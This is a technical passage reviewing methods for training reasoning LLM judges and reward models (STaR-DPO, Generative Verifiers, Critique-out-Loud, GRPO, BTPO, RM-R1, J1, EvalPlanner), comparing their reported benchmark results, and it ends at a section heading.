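Contrast beat imitation with both judges, and imitation made the smaller one worse overall. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, imitation lowered that judge's score from 52.3% to 46.2%. But the two methods also differed in their data and learning rate. Imitation used human critiques of about 12,000 comparisons, all from HelpSteer3, whereas the DPO pairs came from the full mixture of 60,000, which included mathematics, code, safety and fiction. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the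 weights, was 20 times higher for imitation. The result confirms that DPO on a judge's own traces works well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contrast.

### Why hindsight rationales did well on familiar data

The judge trained on hindsight rationales matched STaR-DPO on both familiar datasets, although it used the same imitation loss as STaR-SFT. This is probably because hindsight supplies a trace for every comparison, so the judge learns from all the labels. The answer-only judge also learned from all the labels, without any traces, and it too reached about 73 to 74% on UltraFeedback.

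On RewardBench, the hindsight judge got worse with each round. It ended at 58.2% after training on UltraInteract, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The labels can't be the whole cause, because the answer-only judge trained on the UltraFeedback labels scored 78.9%, compared with 69.5% for the hindsight judge.

The majority-vote results suggest another possible cause. On UltraInteract, a majority vote over 32 samples raised the accuracy of STaR-DPO from 85.6% to 90.2%, but that of the hindsight judge only from 90.4% to 90.8%, so the hindsight judge's samples must have agreed nearly every time. Mahan and colleagues obtained the rationales by asking a model to explain why one named response was better than the other. A rationale written to that instruction may well state the winner in its first sentence. A judge that copies such rationales would produce its verdict first and then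 justify it, which would make it an answer-only judge in practice. Checking where in the trace the verdict first becomes predictable would test this, but Mahan and colleagues don't report such a check.

### Generative Verifiers

Zhang and colleagues also trained judges by imitation in 2024, and their judges did well on problems harder than those in training. Each judge had a narrower task, which was to read a single solution to a mathematics problem and write a trace checking it step by step before answering "Yes" or "No". The researchers averaged the probability of "Yes" over 32 traces.

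Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the traces used to train smaller Gemma judges. Because lucky guesses pass the verdict filter, Gemini was also given a reference solution that reached the correct answer. This solution was left out of the training examples. Traces written with the reference produced clearly better judges than traces written without it. Training on several traces for each solution also helped, perhaps because their errors differ and the judge is less likely to learn any one of them.

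In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both. The solution being judged gives the price of the pair as $8, but the correct price is $16. A scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning judge calculated the price itself, found the error, and gave a score of 0.0015.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the judge to solve problems, by adding a second imitation loss:

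$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{traces and verdicts})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{correct solutions})$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the share of problem solving in training. Some problem solving improved the judge on every task tested, but too much made it worse.

For the main test, a language model wrote many solutions to each problem and the judge selected one, a procedure called best-of-N. Judges trained only on grade-school problems raised the share of problems solved in MATH, a set of high school competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%. In abstract algebra, the share rose from 37.9% to 53.5%, although a scalar verifier reached 50%. The Gemma judges also selected better solutions than Gemini 1.0 Pro did when prompted as a judge, even though Gemini had written their training traces. Gemini had reference solutions when it wrote the traces but not when it judged.

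### Critique-out-Loud

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) combines a written critique with a scalar score. The model reads a prompt $x$ and one answer $y$, then writes a critique $c$. A small extra layer converts the model's internal state into a score $r(x,y,c)$. The critique serves as the reasoning trace, and the score replaces a written verdict.

Training has three steps. The model learns to write critiques by imitating those of a much larger one, Llama 3.1 405B. It then writes its own critiques of all the answers, and these replace the originals in the training set. Finally, the developers train the scoring layer and the rest of the model together on

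$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,c_c)-r(x,y_r,c_r)\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{critiques})$$

where $c_c$ and $c_r$ are the critiques of the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second preserves the model's ability to write critiques.

This loss contrasts two answers, whereas STaR-DPO contrasts two traces about the same answers. The preference labels therefore teach the model to score an answer given a critique, but they don't directly reward critiques that lead to better scores. Ankner and colleagues also didn't filter the critiques, which Zhang and colleagues argued would produce poor checking on reasoning tasks. The critiques still raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with scalar models trained on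 the same preferences.

The second training step was essential. When Ankner and colleagues skipped the replacement and trained the scoring layer on Llama 405B's critiques, accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters, more than the whole gain from adding critiques, and by 3.03 points at 70 billion. A plausible explanation is that the scoring layer learned to rely on those critiques, then had to score answers using its own model's weaker ones.

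### Do off-policy traces cause the loss?

Mahan and colleagues suspected that hindsight rationales hurt the judge on RewardBench because they are off-policy. The earlier calculation makes this idea precise. The average gradient over all traces is zero when the judge writes them itself, so their shared wording has no net effect. If the traces come from another writer, the average is no longer zero, and imitation also moves the judge towards that writer's vocabulary, order and style.

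Evidence from the 2024 experiments points in both directions.

| Off-policy traces | What the writer was given | Result on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight rationales, UltraFeedback (Mahan and colleagues) | The verdict | 69.5% on RewardBench, 8 points below the untrained judge |
| GPT-4's traces, one round (Mahan and colleagues) | The comparison only | 69.6% on RewardBench, 8 points below the untrained judge |
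| Llama 3.1 70B's traces, one round (Mahan and colleagues) | The comparison only | 77.1% on RewardBench, about level with the untrained judge |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro's traces (Zhang and colleagues) | A reference solution | Better selection of solutions on harder mathematics |
| Llama 3.1 405B's critiques (Ankner and colleagues) | The answer only | 3 to 6 points worse on RewardBench than with the model's own critiques |

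In the experiments of Mahan and colleagues, the best support for the view that off-policy traces lower accuracy is the recovery after GPT-4's traces, described earlier. The judge recovered during further rounds of training on its own traces rather than on more of GPT-4's, so more data alone can't explain the improvement. But the judge that started from the 70B model's traces lost accuracy on RewardBench only after it switched to its own. If off-policy traces were the main cause of that loss, accuracy should have dropped in the first round.

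The hindsight and GPT-4 judges also failed differently. GPT-4's traces lowered accuracy on familiar data too, to 62.9%, whereas hindsight rationales raised it to 73%. A mismatch in style could explain the GPT-4 judge's results. The hindsight judge seems more likely to have learned one dataset very closely at the expense of other data.

The difference in learning rates could produce that pattern. Mahan and colleagues list a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ for imitation of hindsight rationales and $10^{-6}$ for STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO. A rate 20 times higher would help the judge fit its training data and make it lose more of what it learned in earlier training. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the traces' origin from that of the learning rate. This objection probably doesn't apply to the runs on GPT-4's traces, which were a variant of STaR-SFT and presumably used its lower rate.

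Ankner and colleagues come closer to a direct test because they changed the source of the critiques while keeping the architecture and preference labels fixed. Their result is good evidence that a scoring layer should be trained on the kind of critique it will later take as input. It is weaker evidence about hindsight rationales, which also differ from ordinary traces because the writer knows the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues gave their writer a reference solution, and their judges benefited, but a reference solution helps the writer find the actual error, while a bare verdict only indicates which side to argue for.

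To separate these factors, a clean test would train the same judge separately on four versions of the same comparisons. The traces would be written either by the judge or by another model, and the writer would either be told the verdict or not. Every version would need the same number of examples and training steps. The experimenters would use one learning rate throughout or tune it separately for each version, and they would repeat each run with several random seeds. They would also keep only the comparisons that have all four kinds of trace, because otherwise the versions whose writer knew the verdict would include more of the difficult ones.

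To separate the effects of style and content, the judge could also rewrite the other model's traces in its own words, keeping every argument, and train on the result. Whether performance on unfamiliar data still dropped would show whether the arguments or the foreign wording caused the drop. Measuring how probable each set of traces is under the untrained judge would show how far off-policy the traces are. It might also explain why traces from the 70B model, which is in the same Llama family as the judge, did no immediate harm when GPT-4's did.

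## Reinforcement learning on traces and distillation from a stronger judge

In reinforcement learning, a judge trains on traces it has just written, which avoids the problem of training on another model's style, and developers need only the correct verdicts. Many developers still start with traces from a stronger model, and experimental results differ on how much those traces help.

### How GRPO trains a judge

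For each comparison, the judge writes a group of traces, often eight, and each trace ends in a verdict. A program compares each verdict with the label and assigns a reward $r_i$, such as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how far each trace did better or worse than its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

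Suppose six of eight verdicts are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each trace with a right verdict gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each trace with a wrong one gets about −1.73. The optimizer raises the probability of every token in the right traces and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. If only one verdict were right, that trace would get +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, because the rarer outcome always gets an advantage that is larger in magnitude per trace.

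If all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the judge learns nothing from that comparison. A judge with a 50% chance of being right on each sample produces such a group less than 1% of the time. At 90% it does so 43% of the time, and at 95% it does so 66% of the time. So as the judge improves, a growing share of the traces use compute without changing the judge.

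The advantages in a group sum to zero, so wording that appears equally in all eight traces gets no net push. GRPO thus benefits from contrast between traces, as STaR-DPO does with its pairs. But like the verdict filter, it rewards false sentences in a successful trace along with sound ones, because all tokens in a trace have the same advantage. Over many comparisons, errors unrelated to the verdict should average out, but a bad argument that often coincides with the right label will not.

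The optimizer usually makes several updates from one batch of traces, and GRPO limits how far these can go. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated judge, divided by its probability under the judge that wrote the trace. Training maximizes the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.2 and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.3. Once a token in a right trace has become 30% more likely, making it likelier still brings no further gain. The same holds for a token in a wrong trace that has become 20% less likely. Many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in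 RLHF, but Liu and colleagues found that it didn't help and left it out.

### Rewards that cancel out

GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, which removes some differences between reward schemes. Chen and colleagues give their RM-R1 judges +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, while Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) use 1 and 0 in *J1*. When six of a group's eight verdicts are right, both schemes give the right verdicts an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73.

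A bonus can cancel out in the same way. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, wanted their judges to give the same verdict whichever answer came first. They sampled a group of traces for each order and took the majority verdict in each group. If both majorities were right, every correct trace earned an extra point. But this doubles all the correct rewards in a group from 1 to 2 and leaves the wrong ones at 0. The standard deviation also doubles, so dividing by it leaves the advantages unchanged. Raychev and colleagues point this out and attribute none of their judges' improvement to the bonus.

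Whitehouse and colleagues treat order more strictly. They put both orders of a pair in the same training batch and give the reward only if the judge is right in both. If each trace is matched with one in the other order, a correct trace earns nothing when its partner is wrong. Rewards can then differ among the correct traces in a group, so the effect doesn't cancel. This adds some noise, since a sound trace can lose its reward because of an error in its partner.

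### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

Judges are commonly trained in two stages: they first imitate traces from a stronger model (distillation), then train on their own traces with GRPO or a similar reinforcement learning method. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the full reasoning ability of an ordinary instruction-following model. They also argue that distillation alone tends to make a judge overfit to patterns in the traces it copies.

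Their first stage used the 8,700 arguments from o3 and Claude described earlier. The second stage used labelled pairs from existing datasets of general preferences, code and mathematics. They also tried a separate reward for correct formatting, but it made no significant difference, which they attribute to the judge having already learned the format during distillation.

Chen and colleagues also trained judges from models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, its large reasoning model, using 800,000 examples. These models already wrote long chains of reasoning, so the researchers went straight to reinforcement learning. *Reward Reasoning Model* also starts from models distilled from R1 and uses reinforcement learning without supplying any judging traces.

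J1 was trained from ordinary Llama models, without any supplied traces. Its 22,000 training pairs are synthetic. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model wrote the worse answer in response to an altered version of the prompt, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was an attempt with the wrong result. One variant of J1 reads a single answer and scores it from 0 to 10. It still learns from pairs, because the traces for both answers earn a reward if the better answer gets the higher score.

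DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes its own principles for a request, criticizes the answers against them, and scores each answer. The same format works for one answer, a pair or a longer list. Its training set is by far the largest of the four. Whitehouse and colleagues put it at 1.27 million examples for fine-tuning, then 237,000 for reinforcement learning.

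| Judge | Starting model | Judging traces supplied | Labels | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 instruction models, or Qwen models distilled from R1 | 8,700 from o3 and Claude for the instruction models, none for the others | Existing preference, code and mathematics pairs | +1 or −1 for the verdict |
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | None | Constructed pairs | 1 or 0 for the verdict, with a version that requires both orders |
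| Reward Reasoning Model | Models distilled from R1 | None | Pairs with a known better answer | +1 or −1 for the verdict |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma 2 27B | Sampled traces that passed a filter, some written with hints | Existing preference data | A rule applied to the scores |

J1 is the only one of these judges that learned to reason about answers without copying reasoning from a stronger model. Reward Reasoning Model uses no judging traces, but its starting models had been trained to imitate R1 on other tasks.

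### Comparing the recipes on one judge

The four judges differ in too many ways to show which recipe works best. Raychev and colleagues compared several recipes on one model, Qwen3-4B, using pairs of short stories written by people on Reddit. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter answer-only judge on preferences inferred from Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used this "gold judge" to label the pairs for training and testing the smaller judges.

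| Recipe for Qwen3-4B | Agreement with the gold judge (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.0 |
| STaR (imitation of its own filtered traces) | 60.7 |
| Imitation of reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B | 64.7 |
| GRPO | 83.2 |

The STaR result matches what Mahan and colleagues found on UltraFeedback in 2024, where imitating filtered traces also added almost nothing. GRPO gained 23 points. In a related run, the judge's score rose from 59.7% to 64.5% after 100 training steps, 71.5% after 200 and 82.3% after 300. Each step used 16 comparisons with eight traces each, so the first 100 steps, or about 1,600 comparisons, were enough to match the judge trained on the larger model's traces.

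The comparison includes no STaR-DPO judge. This is a serious gap because STaR-DPO also learns from wrong traces and clearly beat STaR in 2024. A STaR-DPO judge would probably have had some of the same advantage over imitation that GRPO showed.

J1 offers indirect evidence on whether GRPO trains better judges than DPO. It reused the training data of EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained from the same Llama models with two rounds of DPO. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 73.4% on RM-Bench against EvalPlanner's 68.1%, and 42.0% against 30.2% on JudgeBench, where a judge had to be right with the two responses in both orders. At 70 billion, J1's lead shrank to 0.6 points on RM-Bench and 3.4 on JudgeBench, and it was half a point behind on RewardBench. The two judges also structure their reasoning differently, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results suggest that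 GRPO improves on DPO clearly for small judges and only modestly for large ones.

Raychev and colleagues' test also puts distillation at a disadvantage. The gold judge gives verdicts without reasoning, so the traces came from Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, which may well rank stories differently from the gold judge. Distillation therefore trains a judge to imitate another model's reasoning about fiction, while GRPO trains it directly on the gold judge's choices.

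### When the gold judge also writes the traces

In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which supplies both the labels and the traces. The smaller judges read one answer and score it from 0 to 9. They trained on about 164,000 examples, mostly general requests. Liu and colleagues measure success with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters, scaled here so that 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

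| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, then GRPO | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| GRPO alone | 85.1 | 86.0 |

Distillation added less than one point for the smaller judge and just over three for the larger one. The difference between the recipes was much greater when the judges were used to train policies. Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO after distillation mainly repaired the output format. The distilled judges produced malformed output 5–10% of the time, for instance by repeating themselves or never stopping, and GRPO cut this to less than 1%.

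The reward may have contributed to this result. For a true score $k$ and a predicted score $\hat k$, it is

$$r=1-\frac{(\hat k-k)^2}{81}$$

and a malformed output gets −1. An exact score earns 1 and a score that is off by one earns 0.988. Now take a group with five exact scores, two that are off by one and one malformed output. The advantages are +0.38 for the exact scores, +0.36 for the near misses and −2.65 for the malformed output. The judge learns to avoid malformed output but hardly learns which score was right. If 5–10% of outputs are malformed, between 34% and 57% of groups of eight contain at least one. Once such outputs become rare, small errors count again. With six exact scores and two near misses, the advantages are back to +0.58 and −1.73.

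This repair took a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues report that distillation took two or three passes through the data, at about 10 hours per pass on 8 GPUs. The best GRPO judges needed 100 to 200 steps, at about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 GPUs. That is roughly 160 to 240 GPU-hours for distillation and 640 to 1,280 for GRPO, not counting the compute used to generate the gold judge's traces.

The source of the traces may explain why the two studies' results differ. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the traces contain the reasoning that produced the labels, so a judge that imitates them learns much of the gold judge's standard before GRPO begins. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the traces come from a model with a different standard, so most of the learning has to happen during GRPO. The studies also differ in their tasks and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test. Developers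 who train on human preferences are closer to the situation in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, since a stronger model's arguments may not reflect why people chose an answer.

### Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization

GRPO treats a preference label like the answer to a mathematics problem, which is either right or wrong. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* that this discards the Bradley-Terry model, the probability model behind scalar reward models. Their method, BTPO, keeps that model and adds reasoning to it.

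The judge reads a prompt $x$ and a single answer $y$, then writes a trace $z$. As in *Generative Verifiers*, the developers then ask whether the answer is good and use the probability of "Yes" as its score, written here as $g(y,z)$. They don't have to extract a verdict from the text, so formatting errors can't spoil the score. Since preference data don't include the reasoning, the trace is a latent variable, a quantity that affects the outcome but that nobody observed, and the model has to average over all the traces the judge might write:

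$$p(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[g(y,z)\big]$$

Feng and colleagues use these averages as the strengths in the original Bradley-Terry formula. With $p_c$ for the chosen answer and $p_r$ for the rejected one, the likelihood of the recorded preference and the resulting loss are

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_r},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log p_c+\log(p_c+p_r)$$

Both logarithms contain an average over traces. A common way to simplify such a loss is to replace the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger. Here that would make one term too large and the other too small, so the result would be neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true loss. Feng and colleagues therefore work out the gradient directly:

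$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\frac{p_r}{p_c+p_r}\,\big(\nabla\log p_c-\nabla\log p_r\big)$$

They estimate each part from a few sampled traces, four per answer in their experiments:

$$\nabla\log p\approx\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\log P_\theta(z_i,\text{Yes}\mid x,y),\qquad w_i=\frac{g(y,z_i)}{\sum_j g(y,z_j)}$$

Suppose the four traces about the chosen answer lead to "Yes" with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and those about the rejected answer with 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Then $p_c$ is 0.75, $p_r$ is 0.3, and the judge's probability for the recorded preference is 0.71. For the chosen answer, training most strongly reinforces the trace that led to 0.9, with a weight of 0.30 compared with 0.20 for the one that led to 0.6. For the rejected answer, it most strongly discourages the trace that led to 0.5, with a weight of 0.42.

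The fraction in front of the gradient, 0.29 in this example, is the probability the judge gives to the wrong preference. Feng and colleagues call it the misalignment weight and consider it the main thing missing from earlier methods, which in their view weight all comparisons equally. One formula in the paper has the chosen answer's total in the numerator, but the derivation requires the rejected answer's.

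A short calculation shows where the difference lies. Let $P$ be the judge's probability of getting a comparison right. Each objective pushes the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, upwards with a force that depends on $P$:

| Objective | Force | When $P$ is 10% | When $P$ is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward for right verdicts | $P(1-P)$ | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GRPO, with large groups | $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
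| Bradley-Terry likelihood | $1-P$ | 0.90 | 0.10 |

GRPO weights comparisons unequally because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. It still pushes as hard on a comparison that the judge gets right 90% of the time as on one that it gets wrong 90% of the time, whereas maximizing the likelihood of the label pushes nine times as hard on the second. The extra force helps if the label is correct, but if the label is wrong, it pushes the judge harder toward the mistake.

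Feng and colleagues trained judges from four small models on three kinds of preference data. BTPO gave the highest accuracy in all twelve cases. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B are typical:

| Training | Helpfulness and harmlessness (%) | Following instructions (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| GRPO, both answers together | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GRPO, one answer at a time | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
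| BTPO | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

The GRPO judges scored close to chance in several of these tests, so they are a weak baseline. Feng and colleagues did no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They recorded any accuracy below 50% as 50%, noting that formatting errors usually caused such results. Unlike the BTPO judge, the GRPO judges had to produce a readable verdict or score, so some of BTPO's lead may come from avoiding format problems rather than from its likelihood.

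To check this, Feng and colleagues also tested the published 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, which had been trained in both stages. It reached only 62.7%, 52.2% and 55.0% on the three tests, and further training on their data barely helped. But Chen and colleagues report 70.2% on RM-Bench for an RM-R1 judge of the same size and origin. The prompt may explain some of the difference, because Feng and colleagues left out the detailed instructions on criteria that were in RM-R1's training prompts.

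Their other experiments better isolate the method's effect. With Llama 3.2 3B, removing the misalignment weight lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics. Without the weight, training only widens the gap between $\log p_c$ and $\log p_r$, and can keep widening it indefinitely on comparisons the judge already gets right. Feng and colleagues also gave traces written by the untrained Llama to a scalar reward model. This changed accuracy by at most one point, so the benefit of reasoning in BTPO seems to depend on training the model that writes the traces.

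### Does the starting model have to reason already?

HelpSteer3 (Wang and colleagues) first tried to train a reasoning judge from Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-following model, and failed. It then switched to Nemotron Super 49B, which NVIDIA had made by shrinking the same Llama model and training it to reason. Both judges were trained with GRPO on the same human preferences. The table also includes a scalar reward model trained from the 70B Llama on the same data.

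| Starting model and training | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B, GRPO | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GRPO | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, scalar reward model | 78.5 | 68.9 |

The smaller reasoning model scored 10 points higher than the Llama judge on RM-Bench and nearly 22 points higher on JudgeBench. The gap was widest on tasks that require reasoning. On RM-Bench, the Llama judge was 21 points behind in mathematics but slightly ahead in safety. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method requires a starting model that reasons before it responds. A plausible explanation is that GRPO can only reinforce behavior the judge already shows sometimes. If the judge doesn't check the calculation in any of its eight traces, no reward can make checking more likely.

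J1 contradicts the strong form of this conclusion. Whitehouse and colleagues started from the same Llama 3.3 70B, used no traces from a stronger model, and reached 82.7% on RM-Bench, the same score as the Nemotron judge. Without J1's training, Llama scored 69.5% in their tests.

The two projects differed in their labels and rewards. J1 trained on pairs built so that one answer was worse, including 5,000 mathematics problems with wrong solutions, and its reward depended only on the verdict. The HelpSteer3 judge predicted the annotators' helpfulness score for each answer and the strength of their preference. Its reward fell by the size of each error, and by another 100 points for a formatting mistake. A judge that often broke the format would have learned mostly about format, as in the earlier example with scores from 0 to 9. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so this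 is only a possible cause.

RM-R1 provides a more even comparison, because Chen and colleagues trained judges of three sizes from both instruction models and R1-distilled models. The instruction models went through distillation and GRPO, while the R1-distilled models went through GRPO only.

| Size and starting model | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, instruction model | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
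| 7B, distilled from R1 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 |
| 14B, instruction model | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 |
| 14B, distilled from R1 | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 |
| 32B, instruction model | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |

The reasoning models were better judges than the instruction models on RM-Bench at every size, but worse on RMB. At 7 billion parameters, the instruction model was ahead by almost 5 points on average, after training on only 8,700 examples of judging. General reasoning training seems to help most with mathematics and code, which make up half of RM-Bench's categories. For other preferences, training on a modest number of judging traces can help more.

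With reinforcement learning, a poor choice of starting model also wastes a lot of compute. Training the Nemotron judge on all of HelpSteer3 took 3,264 node-hours, with eight H100 GPUs per node, while training the scalar reward model took 30.

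## The length and structure of traces, and voting over several

Longer traces have generally made judges more accurate, but the gains shrink as traces grow, and they depend on what the trace covers.

### How long a trace should be

In their 2026 experiment, Liu and colleagues collected traces from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and trained a separate Qwen3-8B judge on each set. Agreement is again Krippendorff's alpha against the gold judge at high effort.

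| Effort of the gold judge | Average trace of the trained judge (tokens) | Training examples | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 125,000 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 165,000 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 164,000 | 89.3 |

Each step makes the traces nearly five times as long. The first step gained 6.1 points and the second 3.4.

Liu and colleagues kept a low- or medium-effort trace only if the gold judge made the same decision as at high effort. This held all three judges' labels to the same standard, but it left the low-effort judge with about a quarter fewer examples. The missing examples are those where more thinking changed the decision. They are presumably harder, so some of the 6.1 points may come from the difference in data rather than trace length. The medium and high sets are almost equal in size, so the 3.4 points are a better measure of the effect of length. A 14-billion-parameter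 answer-only judge reached 87.8, more than the 8-billion-parameter judge with 200-token traces, so only the longest traces made up for the model's smaller size. The longest traces also made the judge better at training policies.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared long and short traces from the same model in *Think-RM*. QwQ-32B wrote ten traces for each comparison in HelpSteer2, and they kept the longest one with the right verdict, which left about 6,000 traces. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate these traces, then applied GRPO. Training on the longest correct traces gave higher accuracy than training on the shortest ones on every benchmark they used.

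The selection score in *ReasonGRM* favoured direct traces without detours instead, but added little. One *Think-RM* trace suggests that detours can help a model reconsider an early judgement. The model compares two recipes for tahu gejrot, an Indonesian tofu dish, and at first leans towards answer B because answer A breaks off early. It then checks the ingredients, finds that only A uses the sweet soy sauce typical of the dish, and reconsiders.

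QwQ generates a long reasoning trace, then a shorter explanation for the reader. Hong and colleagues trained one judge on the traces, another on the explanations, and a third on reasons written by HelpSteer2's human annotators.

| Training traces | Average trace on RM-Bench (tokens) | HelpSteer2, held-out (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reasons | 102 | 81.0 | 67.8 |
| QwQ's explanations | 401 | 76.1 | 67.5 |
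| QwQ's thinking | 3,229 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| QwQ's thinking, then GRPO | 1,799 | 81.5 | 75.1 |

The long traces raised accuracy on RM-Bench by almost 8 points, and on its mathematics questions from 58.3% to 71.7%. On held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, length alone did not improve accuracy. A judge trained on short human reasons did about as well there as the long-trace judge after GRPO. GRPO also shortened the traces on RM-Bench by 44% with no real loss of accuracy, although the reward depended only on the verdict. Much of the length the judge had copied from QwQ was therefore unnecessary.

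### Deciding what to check

Prompted judges usually apply the same criteria, such as relevance and depth, to every request. Some developers instead train the judge to choose criteria for each request.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, describe a preference as a weighted sum over criteria:

$$R(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat R(x,y_1,y_2,c_i)$$

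Here $\hat R$ is the preference under a single criterion $c_i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that criterion. Datasets record only the overall preference, so nobody knows the weights. Liang and colleagues have a model build a tree of judgments for each comparison and use it to estimate which criteria matter:

1. The model reads the prompt, without the answers, and lists ten criteria.
2. For each criterion it writes two rubrics, which explain how to apply it.
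3. For each rubric it writes two judgments, each of which scores both answers. This gives four judgments per criterion and 40 per comparison.
4. Within a criterion, the majority verdict stands, and judgments that deviate from it become rejected examples.
5. The criteria with the widest gaps between the two scores move to the front of the list.

The judge is first trained to imitate accepted judgments that also match the human label. DPO then contrasts accepted rubrics and judgments with rejected ones. It also contrasts the reordered list of criteria with the original list.

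Liang and colleagues tested how much the order of the criteria matters by varying the number that a Mistral 7B judge used on Auto-J, a benchmark of human preferences. Excluding ties, the judge trained by imitation scored 70.9% with one criterion and 75.2% with five. After DPO, it scored 78.6% with one and 79.7% with five. DPO apparently taught the judge to start with the most useful criterion, so the other four added little.

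However, a wide score gap shows that the model is confident about a criterion, which may still be unimportant to people. In the chat data that Liang and colleagues examined, 60% of the judge's errors came from preferring the shorter answer. When a user asked who created Superman, one answer gave the two names, and the other added the character's first appearance and publisher. The human-preferred answer was the longer one, but the judge marked it down for details the user hadn't requested, giving too much weight to a reasonable criterion.

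The quality of the trees also depends on the model that generates them. The main judges were trained on trees generated by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When Llama 3.1 8B generated its own trees, the resulting judges scored up to 25.9 points lower than the main judges in some categories.

EvalPlanner, which Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaces the list of criteria with a free-form plan. The judge writes the plan $k$ from the prompt alone, then carries it out on the two answers in a passage $e$ (the execution), and finally gives its verdict $v$:

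$$P(v\mid x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_k\sum_e P(k\mid x)\,P(e\mid k,x,y_1,y_2)\,P(v\mid e,k,x,y_1,y_2)$$

Because the judge hasn't seen the answers when it plans, the plan can't already argue for one of them.

In one example, the user supplies a sentence about a French pub called The Phoenix and asks for the pub's name and type. The plan is to check that the answer gives both attributes correctly and nothing else. One answer adds the location and price, so it loses. The plan also includes a reference answer that gives the type as "French pub", so the execution counts "pub" as an error in both answers. This doesn't affect which one wins, because it counts equally against both, but it shows that a mistake in a plan can carry over into the execution.

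To train a judge, Saha and colleagues sample five plans per comparison and eight executions of each plan, four for each order of the answers. They first train the judge to imitate one correct trace per comparison, then run two rounds of DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect traces. They found that free-form plans worked better than plans restricted to predefined components, but this comparison doesn't test whether a judge needs a plan at all.

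They also expect DPO to improve the plans. But in their formula, the two traces in each pair share the same plan and differ only in the execution, so the plan's probability appears in both halves of the DPO loss and cancels out. With pairs built this way, DPO directly rewards better execution, and plans can improve only as a side effect or through the imitation stage.

### A second pass over the likely problems

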